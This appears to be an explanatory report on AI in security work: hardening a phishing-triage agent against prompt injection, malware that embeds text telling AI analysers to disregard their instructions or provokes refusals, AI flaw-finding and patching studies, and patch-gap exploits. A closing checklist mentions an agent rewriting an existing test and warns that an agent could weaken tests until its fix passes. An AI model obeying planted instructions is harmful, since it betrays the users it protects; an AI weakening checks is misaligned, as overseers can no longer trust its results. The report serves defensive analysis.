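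| Two models | One model uses the tools but never sees the email. The other reads it, has no tools, and stores its findings under names that the first can pass on but not open | Put false information into the findings |
| Program written in advance | The model writes a short program before opening the email, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that the program handles |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test. It lists three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with outsiders. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these within one session. The phishing agent has all three. Since it has to read strangers' emails, it must lose either its access to other mailboxes or its power to close alerts and contact outside addresses.

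Requiring a person's approval for risky actions also satisfies the rule, but Meta warns that people may approve actions without checking them. An analyst who has approved 200 correct decisions in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

None of these designs prevents an email's text from misleading the model about that same email. The company can treat this much like padding, by letting the model's reading of an email add suspicion but never remove it. A link to a listed phishing site would then keep the alert open whatever the email said. This again causes more false alarms, and a company that buys an agent to close alerts will not want to ban automatic closing entirely. It could allow automatic closing only when checks that ignore the email's wording, such as the age of the linked domain and the verified identity of the sender, also indicate that the email is safe.

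Limiting an agent's actions can also stop it from completing ordinary tasks. In the test by Ma and colleagues, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that were not under attack completed 70.2% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 45.6% with DRIFT. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. But filters are easy to add to an existing agent, and Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

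The wording of the task also matters. Adaptive injections got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and all its details, but 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection can look like one more item on such a list. The company should therefore ask its agent a specific question, such as whether a message links to a login page, rather than tell it to deal with the message as it sees fit.

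### Security tools that read what attackers write

Malware detectors, code reviewers and alert-reading agents all examine material that an attacker may have written to manipulate them. A malware detector that counts harmless features as evidence that a file is safe has the same weakness as the points-based filter, because an attacker can add harmless code that never runs. If the tool uses a language model, an attacker can also put instructions to the model in the file being checked.

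Some malware now contains text meant to interfere with AI analysis. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a sample with text telling any AI that analysed it to disregard the instructions it had been given. The attempt failed against some language models, and the sample looked like an unfinished experiment. A year later, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reported spyware that began with text on forbidden subjects, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue or reach a verdict before it got to the malicious code. Ordinary pattern searches and checks on the program's behaviour still worked.

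WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, from the security company ESET, describes how even a comment in the code can disrupt an AI-assisted analysis by making the model refuse. An attacker can add such a comment without changing how the program runs. The hosted models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs did so without any such trick, which suggests that an attacker could provoke refusals on purpose.

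*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing prompt injection tools to target AI agents. Amazon has also seen attackers begin to probe AI-based code systems, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). These reports show that attackers are interested, but not how often the attacks work against security products in use.

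The company should hold any file whose analysis ends in a refusal or an error, or does not finish. Otherwise an attacker could get a file through just by stopping the analysis. An attacker could abuse this rule by sending thousands of files that provoke refusals, so the company needs a second tool to sort the held files, preferably one that does not use a language model. Text addressed to an AI inside a program or an email is a strong warning sign, because it rarely has an honest purpose there. A search for such text will miss most rewordings, as David C warns about block-lists in general, but each match is worth having an analyst check.

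An AI code reviewer needs the same limits as the phishing agent. If it reads changes that strangers propose, it should have no access to passwords and no permission to accept the changes. It can post comments for the project's own programmers, but they should not count its approval toward the approvals a change requires.

David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and investigating failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right. For the phishing agent, clear signs in the logs that someone is attempting an injection would be an attempt to open a mailbox unrelated to the alert, or a run of closed alerts whose explanations repeat phrases from the emails.

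## Using AI to find software flaws before attackers do

The agents that broke into Hugging Face found two unfixed flaws in its dataset loader. A company can run the same kind of search on its own code before attackers do. The company in the phishing example would start with the scripts that open attachments, since any stranger can send those scripts a file.

### How an AI searches for a flaw

The first task is to choose which code to search, because much of a large program never handles input from outsiders. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the model rates every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines fixed values gets a 1, and one that reads data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work at once, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy searches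 a different file, which makes them less likely to report the same flaw hundreds of times.

Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. One flaw found this way was in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But someone could make a file with 65,536 slices in a frame, and because numbering starts at 0, the last slice would be number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat empty space beside the frame as part of that slice and write data outside the memory set aside for it.

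The next step is to reproduce the flaw by building such a file, running the program on it and seeing whether it crashes. The model then judges whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. This flaw lets an attacker put only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite turned it into a flaw. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing (feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes) but missed the flaw, probably because a random file almost never has that many slices.

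Before reporting flaws, the searchers have to remove duplicates, because one mistake can crash a program in several places and look like several flaws. They then send a private report to the software's maintainers, with the input that triggers the flaw and sometimes a proposed fix. They commonly give the maintainers about 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing the details.

### Why reproduction matters

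A model that only reads code can report a convincing flaw that does not exist. For example, the company's attachment script might copy file names into a space of 255 characters without checking their length. If the mail server already shortens every name to 200 characters, no email can trigger the problem. The script alone would not show this, but the model could detect it by sending a test email with a very long file name through the whole system.

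A tool called AddressSanitizer makes it almost automatic to check for mistakes in how a program uses memory. It stops the program and reports an error as soon as the program touches memory it should not. Anthropic's researchers sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and that they could check this way, and all 112 were real.

Other flaws do not cause a crash. If an employee can open a colleague's payslip by changing a number in a web address, the program runs normally and no tool raises an error. The searchers can still reproduce the flaw by logging in as one employee and fetching another's payslip, but a person or a written rule has to establish that the payslip was supposed to be private.

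Trying to reproduce a suspected flaw can also lead to false alarms or missed flaws. A test might trigger the flaw by calling an internal part of the program directly, with an input that an outsider could never get that far. A failed attempt does not prove the code is safe, because the model may have been right about the flaw but built the wrong input to trigger it.

### From DARPA's contests to general models

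In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and exploited their opponents', all without human help. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and finished last. The systems relied on fuzzing and on calculating which inputs lead to which parts of a program. DARPA had made their job easier by using specially written programs on a simplified operating system.

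DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software with planted flaws, and entrants could use language models. In the final, seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, about four-fifths, and 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

Individual researchers were using general models in the same way by then. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 40 million lines of code, and Heelan thought o3 had a reasonable chance of helping with problems that fit into fewer than 10,000.

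### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically to find flaws. The model's ability to find them came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In about a month of testing, it found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers gave each copy of the model a program and little more than a request to find a security flaw in it.

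The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash any machine that accepted ordinary network connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. Together, the runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, many of them less serious. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost would be about $500 each.

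Anthropic says the model found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders could check few of these at the time, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes of some of the undisclosed findings so that it can later prove it already had them. It also hired security contractors to review reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence about the model's severity ratings, but Anthropic paid the reviewers, and the 198 reports had already passed its own checks.

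Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work on their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists the 12 launch partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, though they had not yet disclosed most of them.

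### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a search of the Linux kernel for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An attacker who got a program running on the phishing company's file-opening machine could use such a flaw to escape the restrictions on that program.

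The search used several groups of AI agents. Scouts picked out the code most worth searching, about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the Linux kernel, according to OpenNET's Russian report *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Analysts read that code and flagged suspicious logic. Triage agents tried to reproduce each flaw on an isolated virtual machine. Exploit agents then tried to gain full control of a standard Linux system with its usual protections switched on. The pipeline also drafted fixes for people to review.

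Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage. The last column of the table shows the total cost of $1.21 million divided by each number.

| What the agents produced | Number | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $525 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | $703 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,037 |
| Distinct flaws that give full control | 948 | $1,279 |

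The agents could not reproduce 584 of the possible flaws, about a quarter. If OpenAI had reported those too, checking them at two hours each would have taken one maintainer about 29 weeks.

The $1,279 figure covers only the charge for using the models. It excludes the cost of model training, the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its results, and the work of Linux's maintainers, who have to check each report and its fix. If those checks took half a day per flaw at $100 an hour, they would add about $379,000, or nearly a third. Maintainers say they are already "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

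Some of the 948 flaws were not new. When OpenAI published its results, developers had fixed 61 and were publicly discussing another 299. The Linux community did some of this work independently. If 200 of the flaws were already known, for example, each new one would have cost about $1,620.

OpenNET compares the AI's cost with the prizes for a similar exploit at two hacking contests, which range from $20,000 to $70,000, or 16 to 55 times as much. But a prize is not the same as the cost of a person's work, because it also has to compete with what other buyers would pay for the exploit.

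Protections on the machine still made a large difference. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the privilege exploits worked on the Linux system Google uses for its kernelCTF contest, which has stronger protections and exposes fewer features to attackers. That is still a lot for one search, since all the entrants in 2026 had together demonstrated 26. A company that cannot install every fix at once can reduce its risk by turning off kernel features it does not use.

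### Whether the model has to be specialised

Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI used an unreleased model specialised for security work in its October search. A similar search in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. The October search found almost six times as many at about 40% of the cost per flaw, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel.

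This does not show how much specialisation helped, because the October model was also newer and OpenAI may have improved the rest of the system in between. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws without special training, so a strong general model can do this work. Both companies also gave their models tools for running and testing programs, and a model without those tools could only guess at flaws.

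### Did early access help defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI reported results from their own tools, while Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records to study whether Project Glasswing changed outcomes for the companies in it. His study covers all 176,384 flaws that received a standard public identifier between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database.

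The main comparison is between 13 firms with early access (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could join later. Mosk compared how much each group's disclosures grew from the six months before the launch to the six months after. Suppose the firms with access went from 10 disclosures a month to 30, while the others went from 10 to 15. Disclosures tripled in the first group and grew by half in the second, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 divided by 1.5). The estimate assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing.

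Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures compared with the Chinese firms. The table converts Mosk's logarithmic results to percentages and shows how the estimate changes depending on the comparison.

| Comparison | Increase linked to access |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| The same firms, with more weight on those that disclose many flaws | 211% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about 90% |
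| All Chinese firms, after separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch one year earlier | No detectable effect |

Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, made almost no difference, because the nine in the sample disclosed only ten flaws. The 40% estimate is less certain than the main one. It covers only the first two months after the launch, because some of the 26 large firms may have received access in June. But those firms are more like the ones in Glasswing, so the 40% estimate suggests that the main comparison may overstate the model's effect.

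### Anthropic did not choose the firms at random

Anthropic picked large American companies whose software many others depend on. These companies have big security teams and could have increased their searches for flaws even without the model. Mosk found no clear difference in trend before access began and no clear difference at the imaginary launch, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Giving the model to a random half of the companies that wanted it would have been a better test.

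The Chinese firms also work under different rules. They must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the law restricts what they can share with foreigners. If China had tightened these rules in April, its firms would have disclosed less, and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46.

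The increase included high-impact flaws, which rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, relative to the Chinese firms. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that a test can confirm. The increase does not seem to come from the firms clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

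The records of who found the flaws are harder to interpret. The average firm with access went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to 32. But flaws found by outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54. Some of these outsiders may have had Mythos Preview, because the count includes AI laboratories and other companies. Independent researchers did not have it, though they could use public AI models. Part of the increase may therefore be unrelated to Glasswing.

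Researchers who had searched only Glasswing firms' code before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterward, compared with researchers who had never searched it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Mosk suggests that this shift spread some of the benefit to firms without access. The pattern may partly reflect an earlier trend, because these researchers' reports on Glasswing firms were already gradually falling in 2025.

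### Fewer exploited flaws, or only a smaller share

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterward, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. Mosk calls this evidence "suggestive", because only 13 firms had access and attackers exploit few flaws. In the related test over three months, the fall was smaller and could have been chance, and the Chinese firms had only eight exploited flaws. Security firms also take longer to notice attacks on Chinese products, a median of 175 days after disclosure.

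The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to the number at the 26 large firms outside China. Before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If the firms disclosed 380 flaws a month in total, that would be 1.7%. If they disclosed 760 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 0.9%. The fall in the share therefore does not mean that Glasswing prevented attacks.

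The result is still somewhat reassuring, because Mosk found no evidence that publishing twice as many flaws gave attackers twice as many to use. The numbers rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit could also take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed many of that summer's zero-days before the launch.

Attackers may have left the additional flaws alone because defenders found them just before attackers would have. Or attackers might never have found or wanted them, in which case fixing them gained little.

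### Why more disclosures do not mean safer computers

A company becomes safer only when it installs the fix, and Mosk's data do not show when companies did so. Suppose the company in the phishing example takes a month to update its attachment software, and the software's maker discloses 40 flaws that month instead of 20. Until the company updates, attackers can look up all 40 flaws and use them against it. A company that updates slowly could therefore be less safe for a while because its supplier searched more thoroughly.

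The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of how many flaws remain. Finding 50 flaws helps much more in a program that has 100 than in one that has 5,000. Programmers also keep adding code, some of which contains new flaws.

### How to judge a flaw-finding tool

A company that wants to buy such a tool should try it on its own code and count the independently confirmed flaws it finds. It should also count false reports, because its staff have to check those too. The table compares two imaginary tools, assuming that each report takes three hours to check and that staff time costs $80 an hour.

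| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 15 |
| Confirmed flaws | 20 | 12 |
| False reports | 80 | 3 |
| Charge for the tool | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of checking | $24,000 | $3,600 |
| Total cost per confirmed flaw | $1,250 | $550 |

Tool A is cheaper than tool B only if the company ignores the cost of checking, but it also finds more flaws. If it finds everything that tool B does, the eight additional flaws cost $2,300 each. That could be worth paying to find flaws in the scripts that open strangers' files, but not in an internal tool that only two engineers can reach. The company should also count severe flaws separately, because a tool can reach a high total by reporting trivial ones.

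Missed flaws are the hardest to count. A company can test a tool on an old version of a program and count how many since-fixed flaws it misses. But the model's training data may describe those flaws, so the company should use flaws that became public after the model was trained. It could also plant its own, as DARPA did, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

Running two tools separately on the same code gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the second tool found half of what the first one found. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 30 imply a total of about 60. The two tools together found 50, so about 10 remain. This works only if the tools miss flaws independently. Two language models will often find the same easy flaws and overlook the same hard ones, so the number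 remaining is probably higher.

A search that finds no flaws is weak evidence that code is safe. OpenAI's July search found 166 privilege flaws in the Linux kernel, and the October search found 948. Most of the 948 were probably already in the kernel in July, and even the October search concentrated on 7% of the code.

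## Fixing the flaws and getting the fixes installed

Suppose the open-source program that unpacks the phishing company's attachments has the flaw described earlier, a 255-character space for file names with no length check. After an AI finds it, several people have to act before the company is safe.

| Step | Who does it | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw and judge its severity | The finder, a hired security firm or the program's maintainers | AI produces reports faster than experts can check them |
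| Write the fix | Usually the maintainers, though the finder may propose one | Few people know the program well |
| Test the fix | The maintainers, with automatic tests | The existing tests may not cover the repaired code |
| Release a new version | The maintainers, or the company that sells the program | The release schedule |
| Install it | Everyone who uses the program | Staff may want to test it first, and may have to stop work to install it |

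### Where the reports queue

The first backlog forms when researchers have to confirm that flaws are real. When Anthropic began searching Firefox for flaws, its model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser while its researchers were checking and submitting the first flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk.

The queue has grown since. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. At two hours each, reviewing the other 31,590 would take one person about 35 years.

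Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that scans projects for free when their maintainers ask. The maintainers can then check the findings themselves. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all the findings.

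Both measures shift the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is far worse than the 94.2% figure suggests. One project is not enough to overturn that figure, but reviewers hired by Anthropic may count some mistakes as security flaws when a maintainer would not.

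### How large the repair backlog is

VulnCheck, a security company, based its review on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217. Maintainers had received about 5,100 reports by 2 November, so about 4% had a recorded fix. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Openwall (2026) quotes from the dashboard.

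VulnCheck treats these numbers as evidence that Glasswing has failed. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. The ledger also lags behind. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Anthropic added most of the ledger's entries after 8 September, so many maintainers had probably had their reports for less than the usual 90 days.

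The two companies also explain the ledger's 1,670 duplicates differently. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says many of the duplicates repeated its own findings. If so, maintainers had to read the same report twice, which Anthropic could have avoided by comparing reports before sending them.

Even VulnCheck's higher count is only 63 flaws a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than six years to deal with the reports they already have. Companies with paid security teams seem to move faster, since Mosk found that the Glasswing firms now publish flaws much sooner after reserving an identifier.

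### Patch the Planet

In June, OpenAI announced a different approach in *Patch the Planet* (2026). Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the flaw, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct its severity rating. They also write and test fixes, but the maintainers decide which ones to accept.

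Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and publicly proposed 64 code changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Some of the changes added tests or features instead of repairing flaws, and one made a confirmation message clearer. Within hours, the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web connections, wrote and accepted fixes for all eight problems reported to them. That is only one project, but it suggests maintainers can work quickly when someone has already checked the reports.

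This checking takes a lot of engineers' time. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, and a team of 35 would need a year to review Anthropic's remaining findings at two hours each. Maintainers can reduce the work by writing down what counts as a flaw in their project and how severe each kind is. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without this guidance, and that one project's security documentation greatly reduced false reports.

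### How a fix can stop the demonstration and leave the flaw

AI can also write the fix. Suppose the flaw report for the attachment program comes with a demonstration: a zip archive containing a file with a 300-character name. An AI then adds a length check to the code that opens zip archives. The demonstration no longer works, but the code for another archive format copies names in the same unsafe way, so an attacker can send that kind of archive instead.

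A fix can also be too broad. If the AI makes the program reject every name longer than 100 characters, the program stops the attack but loses some genuine attachments. A better fix checks the length at the one place where the program copies names, and shortens any that do not fit.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby packs the values for a command into a list when there are 15 or more, and another part unpacks them. Because of a wrong number in the first part, the second part sometimes tried to unpack a list that did not exist, and crashed. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar command still triggered the flaw, and mruby could now silently use the wrong values. The developers had instead corrected the wrong number in the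 first part.

### Tests of AI-written fixes

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) of Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects to fix. They checked each repaired program by running the demonstration of its bug ten times, then the project's existing tests, and finally the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix.

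| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those fixes failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests caught few bad fixes. More help with the task mainly improved how often a model stopped the crash. When told how to build and test the C and C++ programs, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 92% of cases, up from 72%, but passed the maintainers' tests in only 36%, up from 28%.

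A fix that fails the maintainers' tests may still close the security flaw. For example, one possible fix for a crash in the programming language PHP rejects some combinations of numbers and text that PHP is supposed to accept. It removes the danger but breaks programs that rely on those combinations. The 60.7% figure is therefore based on whether fixes do what the maintainers wanted, which is a stricter test than whether they close the flaw.

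Le and colleagues ran each model once and tested only Claude models, none newer than Opus 4.7. The bugs and their fixes were public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by moving old flaws into newer versions of the programs and changing the surrounding code. They also tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three best agents in that study stopped the original demonstration of the flaw in more than 97% of 213 tasks. The rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried related inputs, and to about half when they also checked that harmless inputs still gave the right results. So these agents' fixes broke something else more often than they left the flaw open. The researchers chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix of flaws.

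In August, the password company 1Password published a more pessimistic study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in programs such as Linux and Chrome. The flaws were all published between March and May 2026 and needed complicated fixes. The models' instructions varied, and some contained mistakes. A fix counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The two models graded the fixes, and the researchers averaged their grades.

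By this standard, 26% of the fixes succeeded. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Better guidance greatly improved the results, according to the same article.

Trail of Bits disputed the 1Password study. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises its objections: some instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test anything, and the models used only their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 86% of the fixes blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute, because the study criticises two fixes from Patch the Planet. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for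 Industry Research*, by former Trail of Bits employee Hussain (2026), lists further problems with the study, including arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research.

The two percentages measure different things. A fix can block the supplied exploit and leave other ways in, so 86% is an upper limit on how many fixes worked. A team that gives its model correct instructions and lets it run tests would probably do better than 26%. Neither figure is a good guide to simpler flaws, and the thousands of fixes in the study all address the same six flaws. The study did not test GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Mythos Preview, and all three studies were published before the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

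An AI-written fix is a useful draft that an expert still has to check. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complicated fix often takes as much understanding as writing one. When it does, AI saves maintainers little time. It should save more time on a simple mistake, such as a missing length check, because a maintainer who knows the program can review a few changed lines quickly.

### The patch gap

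The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before releasing the version that contains them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. An attacker who recognises such a fix can work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version.

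The research group Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do this alone (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The group gave GLM 5.3 only information that was public when each tested Firefox version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions.

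| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM 5.3 |
| 17 September | The test period begins with Firefox 156.0 |
| Until 26 October | Versions 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1 follow. Each is open to an exploit built from fixes that Mozilla has published but not yet shipped |
| 27 October | Mozilla releases Firefox 159.0, which closes a second flaw that the latest exploits also needed |
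| 29 October | Epoch AI publishes its report |

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, which included running early experiments and building a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work.

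The model needed the second flaw, which was not public, to get past the protections in the latest versions of Firefox. Mozilla has now fixed that flaw, so similar attacks should be more difficult. The group also spent around $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome without success, but does not consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

Keeping a program's source code secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the finished program. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and from 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

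### Ways to shorten the gap

Suppose a fix becomes public on 5 October and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. The maker releases the new version on 12 October, and the company installs it two weeks later. The company is then exposed for 19 days, from 7 to 26 October. The table shows what each remedy would change.

| Remedy | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
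| None | 7 October | 26 October | 19 |
| The maker releases the fix after three days instead of seven | 7 October | 22 October | 15 |
| The maker keeps the fix private until the release | 14 October | 26 October | 12 |
| The company's machines update automatically within a day | 7 October | 13 October | 6 |
| Private fix and automatic update | 14 October | 13 October | 0 |

**Faster releases** help everyone who installs them promptly. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Epoch AI's exploits took less than two days to develop. Shorter schedules also leave less time to find mistakes in the fixes.

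Makers can also publish **less revealing fixes**. A vague description does little to hide a fix, since GLM 5.3 picked out Mozilla's security fixes anyway. Keeping the code private hides the fix until the release, but fewer outsiders can review it in the meantime, which is a loss for an open-source project. Ament and colleagues also advise against publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

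**Automatic updates** make the largest difference in this example, and the company can switch them on itself. They are also becoming more necessary. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing. But automatic updates also install bad releases quickly, as happened with the malicious versions of LiteLLM. The company could let browsers and operating systems update themselves, and keep the three-day wait for small software packages unless a release fixes a flaw that strangers can reach.

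Some devices cannot be updated, such as an old document scanner whose maker no longer releases fixes. The company can **isolate** the scanner on a separate network where it can send files to one folder and contact nothing else. An attacker who takes over the machine that holds the folder may still be able to exploit the flaw. Isolation can also fail if somebody reconnects the scanner for convenience. The company should investigate any attempt by the scanner to contact another address. If a device that cannot be updated has to open files from strangers, the company should replace it, because isolation does not keep dangerous files from reaching it.

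### Checks before accepting an AI-written fix

The company needs the same checks whether the AI repairs its own scripts or proposes a change to someone else's program.

1. Run the demonstration on the old version and then on the repaired one. It should work on the old version every time, or at least often enough to show that the test is sound. Le and colleagues repeated each demonstration ten times because some flaws appear only occasionally.
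2. Try other inputs and other routes to the same code. For the attachment program, that means long names in every archive format. If one of them still causes a crash, the AI has repaired a symptom.
3. Run a collection of harmless inputs through both versions and compare the results. Any difference needs an explanation. This check misses changes to features that the collection does not use, so it should include unusual attachments as well as common ones.
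4. Have someone who knows the program explain the cause of the flaw and why the change removes it. A fix that only adds a check where the program crashed deserves suspicion. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 older flaws whose real fixes lay elsewhere, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol still changed code along the path to the crash in 64% of its fixes.
5. Keep the tests out of the AI's reach. One agent in the Northwestern study rewrote an existing test while making a correct fix. A less reliable agent could weaken a test until its fix passed, so a person should approve every change to the tests.
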